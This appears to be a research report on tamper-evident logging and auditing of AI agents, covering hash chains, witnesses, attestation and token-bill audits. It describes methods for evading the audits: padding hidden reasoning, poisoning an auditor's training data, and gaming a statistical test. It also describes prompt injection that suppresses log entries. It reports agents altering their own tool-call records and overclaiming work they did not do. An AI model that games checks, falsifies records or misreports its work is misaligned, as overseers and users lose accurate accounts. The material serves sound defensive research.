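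Suppose an intruder takes over the gateway just after record 5. The recorder holds k₆ by then, and the intruder cannot work backwards from k₆ to k₃, the key needed to compute a valid tag for an altered record 3. This property, called forward integrity, protects the records written before the break-in. The intruder can still write false records with valid tags from record 6 onwards.

The protection depends on who has the first key. If the shop generated it and kept a copy, someone at the shop can derive every later key and rewrite the whole log. Evolving keys therefore protect the shop from an intruder much better than they protect a customer from a dishonest shop. Public-key signatures would let an auditor check records without being able to forge them, but the shop could still forge them if it kept the first signing key.

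### Signing system logs fast enough

Evolving keys are harder to use for a log kept by the operating system. Such a log can record the files a tool opens and the programs it starts, beneath the level of the agent software, but a busy machine can generate entries far faster than an agent makes tool calls. Many loggers queue new entries and process them shortly afterwards. An intruder who gains full control of the machine during that delay can alter the entries that describe the break-in before a key signs them.

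*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which signs each log entry immediately, inside the Linux kernel. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores can sign entries without waiting for one another. Nitro also shortens the entries, which averaged 24 bytes in a test that imitates a mail server, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

To save space, Nitro combines the tags into one running value:

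Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ MAC( kᵢ ; rᵢ )

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which combines two strings bit by bit. The running tag fixes a weakness in an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stored its tags unencrypted beside the records. An intruder could delete records 4 and 5 and restore the old tag for the first three, and the shortened log would pass verification. Nitro saves its running tag only occasionally and encrypts it with a value that it then discards, so a later intruder cannot recover the old tag. The saved tags also help an auditor find out how much of a damaged log is still genuine.

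Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, until then the fastest tamper-evident logging system. QuickLog2 lost more than 90% of the entries in six of seven stress tests and 31% in the other, while Nitro never lost more than 2.2%. Nitro also slowed the machine 10 to 25 times less in these tests, and 2 to 10 times less in ordinary applications such as a web browser. Lost entries matter as much as speed because an auditor can't examine a missing entry, whether the logger dropped it or an intruder deleted it.

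The same team added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast existing logger that does not sign its entries. eAudit's overhead rose almost sixfold and its losses about 35-fold, so most of Nitro's advantage comes from designing the logger and the signing together. Nitro's security proof assumes that an intruder cannot read keys from kernel memory before gaining full control, or recover them once the system has overwritten them.

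### Checking one record without reading the rest

A hash chain is slow to check. To show that record 3 belongs to a log of a million records, the shop must give the auditor everything needed to recompute the chain from record 3 to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider a log keeper that many clients use but none trust. The keeper must be able to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that today's log is consistent with what the client saw before. They arrange the fingerprints in a structure called a Merkle tree.

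Here is a Merkle tree for eight records, with f₁ as the fingerprint of record 1, and so on:

```
                     R
             /               \
         p                       q
       /   \                   /   \
     a       b               c       d
    / \     / \             / \     / \
  f1   f2 f3   f4         f5   f6 f7   f8
```

Each letter is the fingerprint of the two values below it, so a = H( f₁ ‖ f₂ ), p = H( a ‖ b ) and R = H( p ‖ q ). The top value, R, is the root.

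Suppose the auditor already knows R and wants to check that record 3, the $900 refund, is in the log. The shop supplies the record and three fingerprints: f₄, a and q. The auditor then computes

1. f₃ from the record itself
2. b = H( f₃ ‖ f₄ )
3. p = H( a ‖ b )
4. R = H( p ‖ q )

and compares the result with the known root. If the shop had changed $900 to $90, f₃ would be different, and so would b, p and R. The auditor never receives the other seven records.

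An inclusion proof, which shows that a record is in the log, needs one fingerprint for each level of the tree. Doubling the number of records adds only one level, so a proof for a log of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach reported that their prototype could add more than 1,750 events and answer more than 8,000 audit requests per second. *Right to History* (2026) cites their result that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events.

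A consistency proof shows that the shop has only added records since the auditor last looked. Suppose the auditor recorded the root R₆ = H( p ‖ c ) when the log had six records. The shop now supplies p, c and d. The auditor computes H( p ‖ c ) and checks that it equals R₆, then computes H( p ‖ H( c ‖ d ) ) and checks that it equals the current root. Because p and c cover the first six records, the shop could not have changed any of them and still passed both checks.

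Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses the same structure. According to *Right to History*, it now protects billions of certificates. In a paper on such logs, Google distinguishes checks that any client can perform from full audits, in which a few dedicated auditors download the whole log. The shop would need both, because a customer can use an inclusion proof to check a refund they know about, but somebody has to read the whole log to find the refund that went to the employee's friend.

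### Checkpoints and witnesses

These proofs are reliable only if the root the auditor starts from is. If the auditor has no earlier root, the shop can delete records 7 and 8 and present the root of the first six. It can also keep two logs, one for the auditor that lists the third refund as $90 and one for the bank that lists it as $900. Each log passes its own checks, so the auditor and the bank can detect this split view only by comparing roots.

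A log keeper can commit to one history by publishing checkpoints. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's record count and root, usually with the time. A witness is a party outside the keeper's control that stores the latest checkpoint it has signed. When the keeper sends a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old checkpoint to the new one, and signs only if the proof is valid. Once a witness has signed a checkpoint for eight records, it will refuse one for six. The witness needs only the counts, roots and proofs, so it learns nothing about the shop's customers.

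Readers can require several witnesses to sign. Suppose there are n witnesses and a checkpoint needs k signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures between them, so at least

2k − n

witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, a split view needs three witnesses to break the rules. If readers accept two signatures out of five, it needs none, because one honest pair could sign each version without ever seeing the other.

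An operator cannot usefully witness its own log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain can be tamper-evident and still leave readers dependent on the operator. A backup server run by the same administrators is no better as a witness, because they can change the log and the stored checkpoint together.

Checkpoints also leave the most recent records unprotected. If the gateway sends a checkpoint every five minutes, an intruder can rewrite up to five minutes of records before any witness has recorded a checkpoint that covers them. An operator can lengthen this window by delaying a checkpoint and blaming a network fault. A fixed schedule makes such delays visible if someone is watching for them.

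The times in a log may also be unreliable, because they come from the recorder's own clock. NovaFabric therefore obtains a signed timestamp from an outside service. The timestamp proves that the data existed by that time, but not when the event happened, since the recorder could have delayed sending the record.

### Storage that nobody can overwrite

The methods described so far can show the auditor that somebody changed record 3, but they cannot restore the original $900. That takes another copy of the record, preferably in write-once storage, which accepts new data but prevents changes and deletions, often until a set date. Some cloud providers offer this as a lock on stored files. Kodathala suggests keeping the latest fingerprint in write-once storage, which is enough to detect a rewrite. Keeping the records there as well would let the auditor recover the original.

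Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. The chain also protects against faults in the storage itself, which Crosby and Wallach identify as a weakness of write-only hardware appliances. These appliances protect a log only if they work correctly, whereas anyone with the chain and a trusted fingerprint can check a copy of the log.

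Each record must reach the storage before an intruder can change it. Some systems make the machine wait until each event has reached storage that nobody can rewrite, but they need special hardware and can slow a busy machine considerably. A gateway has more time to store each record, because a model can take a second or more to produce the next tool call. An off-site copy also protects against loss. Kuan says investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs after the Hugging Face intrusion.

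### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and published roots in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. The prototype intercepts each tool call and records eight groups of fields: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. If the shop used it, the log would list a fingerprint of the customer's email among the sources, so an investigator could connect a $900 refund attempt to the email that prompted it.

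The recorder keeps the full contents of an event apart from a short record that holds their fingerprint, the record's number, the time and the name of the tool. Only the short records enter the hash chain. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H( Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁ )

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch no longer fits the one before it. The recorder publishes each Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and check. Anyone who holds an event and its proof can check them against the published value, which serves as a witnessed checkpoint.

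To test these layers, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events. They tried each attack at ten positions, including the last two records.

| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
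| Present a different branch of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the end of the log, because no later record depended on the last one. The Merkle tree caught them because the recorder had already stored each event's fingerprint when it closed the batch. The simulated log contained exactly 100 full batches, so the tree covered every record. If a log stopped partway through a batch, only the hash chain would cover its last record, and an edit or deletion there would go undetected.

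The 90% result also implies a fairly careless attacker. Someone who recomputed every later fingerprint after an edit would have produced a valid chain, so checking the chain alone would not have revealed the edit. An attacker with full control of the host could also rebuild the Merkle trees. The published root is the main protection against that attacker, and against an operator who shows different branches to different people.

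With every layer on, the recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder prepared a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch, which a working system could do in the background. This overhead should be manageable for real agents, though the check on real data covered only 38 events from five runs of a coding agent.

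The cost of publishing the roots depends on the blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With batches of 10, the cheaper network would cost $22.95. The smaller batches would cut the time an intruder has to rewrite unpublished records from 100 seconds to 10, at one event per second. The cost estimates use measured transaction sizes but assume the fees and the price of Ethereum's currency.

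### What a valid log does not prove

A log can pass all of these checks and still be false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then changed the software so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, because it could show only whether anyone had changed the records after aider wrote them.

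In an invented example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims*, a firm's agent keeps a signed hash chain that lists three emails to outsiders, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The chain is still valid because the missing email was never added to it. Zhao proves that when an operator writes its own log and can leave things out, the log alone cannot establish that every action followed the rules. Adding signatures and checkpoints doesn't change this, because the log would look the same if a violation had gone unrecorded.

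Halo-record, Kuan's package, has the same limit. It runs inside the agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line includes the previous line's fingerprint, and anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. But as Help Net Security explains, the vendor could delete a day of embarrassing entries, recompute the chain and hand over a file that passes the check.

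Kuan proposes having a witness periodically store a checkpoint containing the number of records and the latest fingerprint, a service he plans to charge for. This would expose the deletion if the witness had stored a checkpoint after the Tuesday records were added. It would not help if the agent had never written them, because Wednesday's first record would then contain the fingerprint of Monday's last, with no gap in the numbering, and nothing in the log would cause the witness to refuse its signature.

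## The case for outside witnesses and attested hardware

A gateway protects the shop from its agent, but everyone else still has to trust the shop, which controls the machine, the rules and the signing keys. If a customer says a refund never arrived, or a regulator asks whether the agent kept to its limits, the evidence comes from a company with a stake in the answer. The shop in turn has to trust its model provider, which counts the tokens it bills for. The problem is hardest for rival states that agree to limit the training of large models, since they have little reason to believe each other's logs.

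Witnessed checkpoints cannot reveal a refund that the shop never logged. Finding one requires evidence from outside the log, such as another party's records, proof of which software wrote the log, or measurements of the hardware.

### Records kept by several parties

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes that the user, the agent and each service record their own part of an interaction. Each request would carry a shared identifier. For the kettle refund, Priya's chat program would record her instruction, the agent's side would record the refund call, and the payment processor would record the $80 it paid. An auditor could then compare the three records and find any payment that the processor had recorded but the shop's log had omitted, just as the mail gateway's records revealed the fourth email in Zhao's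 example.

The draft also calls for a record each time an agent's permissions change. It says services should record the request they received rather than the agent's description of it.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a way to give services evidence about the agent's log every time the agent signs in. The authenticator is a separate program that keeps its keys in secure hardware, where neither the model nor the agent software can copy them. It has a different key for each service. Before the agent can use a key, a named person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and an expiry date. A refund would then go as follows:

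1. The agent asks to send $80 through the payment processor. The agent software takes the processor's address from the live connection, so the model cannot substitute another one.
2. The authenticator checks the mandate. If the mandate requires approval for this kind of action, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone and waits.
3. The authenticator records its decision in a hash chain and signs the record with a key that it uses only for records.
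4. It signs the request to the processor. The signed data include the action, a counter that only goes up, and the latest fingerprint in the chain.
5. The processor checks the signature, the counter and the mandate, then issues a short-lived access token.

The fingerprint makes the processor a witness. If the agent later contacts an email service and a delivery company, they also become witnesses to the refund record. The fingerprints also cover refused calls, which no service would otherwise know about. This works only if the services keep the fingerprints and show them to an auditor. The newest records have no outside witness until the agent's next call.

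Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, do not pass through the authenticator. The agent software can report them, and the log labels them as reported by that software. An administrator can also switch the authenticator off, but this would leave a visible gap in the signed signal it regularly sends. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements.

The authenticator also periodically registers a signed statement of its latest fingerprint with a transparency service, an append-only log run by an outside party. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt that fixes the statement's position. The shop then cannot deny that the statement existed or claim that it had different contents. The service's operator could misbehave too, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend registering with several services and comparing them when the stakes justify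 it.

The draft does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude. Collusion is harder when outside parties are involved. To hide a refund, a shop would need the payment processor's help, and the customer's bank would still have its own record. But when an agent only reads the shop's own files, there may be no other party to ask.

### Proving which software wrote the log

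Attestation could have exposed the version of aider that Dai and colleagues altered to write false records. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer whose memory other software on the machine cannot read, including the operating system. If the shop ran its gateway in a TEE, an auditor could check it in these steps:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the gateway software as it loads.
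2. The gateway creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the private half never leaves.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the shop cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the software's fingerprint and the gateway's public key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The auditor compares the fingerprint with that of a version that experts have reviewed. From then on, the auditor accepts only log records signed with the gateway's key.

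If the shop installed a version of the gateway that left out some refunds, the fingerprint would no longer match. The shop might instead restart the genuine gateway from an old saved copy and lose its recent records. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* by having the protected program sign a fingerprint of its state before and after each step. An auditor can then check that each step continues from the one before.

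The same approach can cover a model, although most of the computation then runs on a separate graphics processor. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 can attest together. The protected virtual machine on the Intel processor requests a signed statement of the H100's firmware and settings and checks it before relying on the H100. Both chips are commercial products, so this part of the case does not depend on future hardware.

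Attestation proves which code a machine loaded, but not that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology. For example, an attested gateway that counts refunds by calendar day would still allow $4,000 in refunds around midnight, and its log would record them accurately.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) extend the idea to an agent's configuration. An organisation lists the approved model, tools and system prompt in the agent's identity token, and the agent's host reports what is running now. The organisation that receives a request compares the two. Otsuka and colleagues point out that model cards, in which developers describe their models, give no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. The comparison would fill that gap.

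Nguyen and Husain tested an attack that secretly replaces the approved model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It succeeded every time without ATI's checks and never with them. Across all 14 kinds of attack, the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Some of those figures are inferred from how the checks work, but the share rose similarly, from 40% to 80%, for the 11 attacks tested at every stage. Prompt injection succeeded about half the time with or without ATI, because none of the checks addresses it.

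ATI is an open-source package, but it does not yet have the hardware that attestation needs. The tests simulated all the organisations within a single program, which compared the agent's settings with a stored list. In the released package, the report comes from the calling agent's own host, so a compromised host could send a false one. Anyone with the organisation's signing key can also rewrite ATI's log, and Nguyen and Husain suggest outside witnesses as one remedy.

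### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks on TEEs, called TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use an interposer, a small device that an attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current TEEs encrypt memory. The encrypted value depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

c = E( key; address, data )

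When the same data is written to the same address again, the interposer reads the same encrypted value. TEE.fail uses these repetitions to recover secrets. Battering RAM maps several addresses to the same physical location and extracts secrets through the overlap. A full fix requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so a software update is not enough.

The equipment for this type of attack costs less than $1,000, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), and both Intel and AMD treat the attack as outside what their products are meant to prevent. An attacker who extracted the gateway's signing key could sign false records on any machine, and the records would appear to come from the attested gateway. The payment processor's records would still contradict them, which is a good reason to combine attestation with outside witnesses.

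The risk from these attacks depends on who has physical access to the machine. If the shop rents its gateway from a cloud company, the shop's staff cannot easily reach the memory slots. But a model provider with its own data centre can, and the provider is the party its customers want to check. The attestation statement does not reveal where a machine is, so an operator could run the approved software on a computer in its own office and still pass the check. *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a second statement, signed by the cloud company, to confirm that the machine is in the company's data centre. The customer then has to trust the cloud company to keep attackers away from the hardware.

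### Auditing the token bill

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most major providers charge for these steps but show customers only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usage report for one request to OpenAI's o4-mini. Of the 2,950 output tokens listed, 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the customer could count only 326. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls the risk that providers will overstate these counts token inflation. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect it without making the provider reveal the reasoning.

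*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the provider divide the hidden reasoning into blocks and convert it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The provider arranges the embeddings' fingerprints in a Merkle tree and gives the root to an auditor. The auditor requests a random sample, checks it against the root and scores how well each block fits the final answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens.

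Wang and colleagues' own system, PALACE, needs no such cooperation during an audit. It uses a small language model to predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. In a result they highlight, 63.81% of predictions were within 33% of the true count. Predictions this accurate could expose a provider that doubled its counts, but they could not show a 10% overcharge on a single request.

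Even visible reasoning leaves room for dispute, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. The word "refund" could be one token, or it could be "re" and "fund". *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence over many requests. After request i, the score is

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ · ( 1 + λᵢ Eᵢ )

where Eᵢ is the evidence of overcharging in that request and λᵢ is its weight. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor flags the provider if the score passes 1/0.05 = 20.

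Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, took the part of a dishonest provider and evaded all three audits.

| Audit | How the provider evaded it | Average or net inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Repeated its genuine reasoning | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Planted misleading examples in the auditor's training data | 247% |
| Statistical test | Overstated some requests and slightly understated the rest | 50.85% |

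CoIn checks whether the reasoning is relevant, so a copy of a relevant block also passes this check. At the inflation rate in the table, reasoning that should cost $100 would cost about $1,569. Rejecting identical blocks does not prevent this, because adding a few tokens to a copy changes its fingerprint.

PALACE, an auditor that estimates token counts, learns from examples supplied by the provider. Hoque and colleagues planted examples that paired the phrase "Think harder" with a high token count, and PALACE then predicted high counts whenever an answer contained the phrase. Independent training data would prevent this, but the provider also writes the answers that PALACE audits. When Hoque and colleagues rewrote the answers to be longer, PALACE's estimates rose by 30% on average.

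To evade the statistical test, they overstated every tenth request by 10,000 tokens and understated the others by 41. This works because the score is a product, so many small decreases can outweigh a large increase. For example, nine factors of 0.9 and one factor of 2 multiply to about 0.77, even though the increase of 1 is larger than the nine decreases of 0.1 combined.

An auditor can make evasion harder by choosing CoIn's scoring model only after the provider has committed to its reasoning. Doing so cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. All of these results come from experiments on public datasets, so they show what a provider could do and are not evidence that any company has done it.

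Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable token count needs evidence outside the provider's control. A counting program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) could verify the number of tokens in visible text, but a provider could still feed it padded reasoning that the model never produced. To prevent this, the attestation or a cryptographic proof would also have to cover the model's computation. Hoque and colleagues discuss these remedies but did not build them.

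Du and colleagues did build a prototype, TokenProv, for customers who reach models through a broker. Suppose the shop's agent makes two calls that cost 3 cents and 5 cents. A dishonest broker could submit the receipt for the second call twice and charge 10 cents. Both receipts would be genuine and the total would be correct. In TokenProv, the broker and the provider jointly sign a record whenever the provider accepts a call, and either can send its copy straight to the auditor. The auditor requires exactly one receipt for each accepted call and then recomputes the bill:

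B = (sum of the charges for billable calls) + (permitted fees)

The result must match both the customer's bill and the amount settled. In this example, the auditor would find two receipts for one call and none for the other.

The provider can support the token count on each receipt with different levels of evidence. It can simply sign the count, run the model in a trusted execution environment, or supply a cryptographic proof that the count matches the computation. Proofs take time to produce, so the provider can commit to the necessary data in the receipt and produce the proof only if there is an audit. In a test with eight calls, deferring the proof cut the time the protocol added during service from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

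With signed receipts, TokenProv ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of the speed of an unmodified system across five models, and it rejected all 1,600 attacks in a separate test. These speeds are encouraging, but they apply when the customer still relies on the provider's own count. The test of delayed proofs, which give stronger protection, was much smaller, so their overhead in a large commercial service remains uncertain.

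### Measuring use at the chip and the network link

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), rival states would have to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips were described truthfully and that there were no undeclared uses. A log of declared jobs, however well protected, cannot show that there were no others. Physical measurements could supply a total to compare with the log. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If power meters showed that the chips were busy throughout and the declared jobs accounted for only 6 million, the other 1.2 million would need an explanation. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared jobs on computers that both sides had secured.

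One option is to build a meter into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computation a training run used, which other chips they were connected to and where they were. A US executive order once required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and such a meter could let a regulator check the developer's figure. Similar hardware could also refuse to run without a licence, which would give whoever issued the licences considerable power. The paper lists protection against physical tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem.

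Inspectors could instead attach devices to the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world, designed for traffic between a model and its customers. A separate cluster could later replay the recorded inputs and check that the outputs matched. A secret training run might send nothing over these links until its results left the data centre, so detecting it earlier would require taps on the connections between chips as well.

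Power use can also help reveal training. Training repeats the same steps, so its power draw has a regular rhythm, close to once a second in an example from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). The paper's model of ordinary use, in which the chips answer customers' requests, has no such rhythm. But a data centre's electrical equipment can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, and if that band is close to the rhythm of training, the building's meter no longer picks it up. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses measurements from the chip's own power supply. Its data come from a real NVIDIA H200 and include periods of training hidden within declared customer service.

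A power trace might expose an undeclared training run, but it could not show who asked an agent for a refund or whether the refund was $80 or $900. Baker and colleagues also expect that rival states could get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The options they consider closest to ready are programmes that protect whistleblowers and interviews with the people who run the data centres, neither of which needs new hardware.

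## Whether a model can be relied on to record its own activity

A model could keep its own record for almost nothing, while gateways, witnesses and attested chips all cost money. The shop in the refund example could tell its agent to write a line to a file after every refund. The model's input already contains the customer's email, the tool call and the payment processor's reply. The line could also include the model's explanation for the amount it chose, which a gateway cannot produce.

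Some reasons not to rely on a model's record of its own activity are faults of current models that better training might remove. Others follow from the model's place in the system and would apply even to a model that never made a mistake or lied.

### Reports of work that other software did

A model can only request a refund. Other software moves the money, and the model receives some text back. When the model then writes "refunded $80", it is making a report based on that text, and the report can be no more reliable than the information the model received.

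Suppose a fault in the agent software returns "success" before a refund payment goes through, and the payment then fails. Even an honest and competent model would record a refund that never happened. A more careful model might query the payment processor again before writing its log entry, which would catch the error. But the evidence would then be the processor's answer, which the shop could get without going through the model.

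### No clock, no view of other copies, no lasting memory

A usage record needs a time, but a model has no clock, so any time it writes either came from its input or is a guess. Even a full transcript may not include the time of each action. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from July's Hugging Face incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

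The same weights can also run in many sessions at once, and each session receives only its own text. If 40 copies of the support agent each refund $80, each copy can report its own refund accurately, but none has the information to report that the shop has paid out $3,200 against a daily limit of $2,000.

When a session ends, the model keeps only what the agent software saves and puts into a later prompt. This is why the agent Ash, in *Agents of Chaos*, refused an impostor in one channel but then accepted the same person in a new one. A model asked on Friday what it did on Tuesday can only read Tuesday's notes, if there are any, and it cannot tell whether someone has edited them.

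Engineers can give a model the facts it lacks by adding the time to each prompt, giving its copies a shared ledger and saving notes between sessions. But software outside the model supplies those facts, and that software could write the record itself. A better model would make fewer mistakes with the facts but would still need outside software to supply them.

### Signing keys

Signed records need a secret key, and a model has nowhere safe to keep one. A key in the prompt can leak in a reply, as SudoLM's could, and anyone who can read the prompt can copy it. If training could somehow put the key in the weights, every copy of the model would have the same key, and anyone who obtained the weights would have it too. Making the model more resistant to manipulation would make the key harder to extract through conversation, but an operator could still read it in the prompt.

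A separate program could hold the key and sign whatever the model sends it. This would keep the key safe, but the signature would prove only that the model sent the text. If the model had been misled about a refund, its false record would still carry a valid signature.

Ganesan avoids this by treating the model and every program it starts as untrusted, so only the authenticator writes and signs these records. Ganesan supports this choice with five security incidents from 2025 and 2026. In one group of attacks on coding agents, the safeguards ran inside the agent, and files in the repository it was working on could switch them off. Similarly, text that a model reads during its work could turn off a log kept by the model.

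### One piece of text can change both the action and the report

In the refund example, the customer's email ended with a claim that management had approved a $900 goodwill refund. The attacker could add that goodwill refunds are confidential and do not belong in the activity summary. A model that acted on the first claim might well act on the second. The shop would then lose $900 and have no record of the refund in its log.

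The problem is that the two failures are connected. If A is the event that an attack changes what the agent does, and R is the event that the record fails to show it, the probability of an unnoticed attack is

P(A and R) = P(A) · P(R | A)

Suppose that 2% of attacks succeed and that a separate gateway loses 1% of its records at random. Then 0.02% of attacks would succeed without leaving a record. If the model keeps the log instead, and half of the successful attacks also suppress the entry, 1% of attacks would succeed without leaving a record, 50 times as many.

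Better models reduce the first factor. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The second factor may not improve at the same rate, because any attack that changes the action has already got past the defences that also protect the report.

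A false record can also help an agent reach its goal. METR found that agents had altered tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of these cases were small-scale tests that grew out of efforts to fool an automated scorer. Better training might remove this motive, but nobody could confirm this from records the model could change.

### Claims of work that agents did not do

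Even without an attacker, agents often report work that they have not done. *MCAIR* (2026) defines this failure by comparing two yes-or-no judgments, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. One, φ_exec, is whether the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it completed the task. The other, φ_report, is whether the final report claims that it did. The report is unfaithful when

φ_exec < φ_report

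An agent that fails and reports the failure is therefore faithful. If the refund call returned an error and the agent told Priya so, both values would be 0.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower version of this failure in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review every file in a collection and explain how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Every collection fit in the model's context (the text it can process at once), so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own agent software, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

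The researchers then compared each final report with the tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have read everything, and another 27.5% ended with no mention of the unread files.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
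|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

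Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely to disclose gaps in their reviews. Requiring agents to share the work with sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

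These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to make a thorough review difficult, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A support agent that makes one refund and reports it has much less to get wrong. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared each claim in 435 reports by coding agents, all from real sessions with developers, with the session's records. At least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence in 37.24% of the reports. The developers worked on public code and had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

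Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims by type of error, using sessions in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Agents more often exaggerated the results of real actions than invented something outright. One agent created four files of pending tasks in a folder that already held six, then reported a total of 14. Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user next tried it. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

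This reason is the most likely to disappear with a better model. In Smyth and colleagues' test, the model's context already contained the facts needed for an accurate report. The researchers suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because graders cannot always tell finished work from a convincing summary. OpenAI has blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still hid what was missing in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

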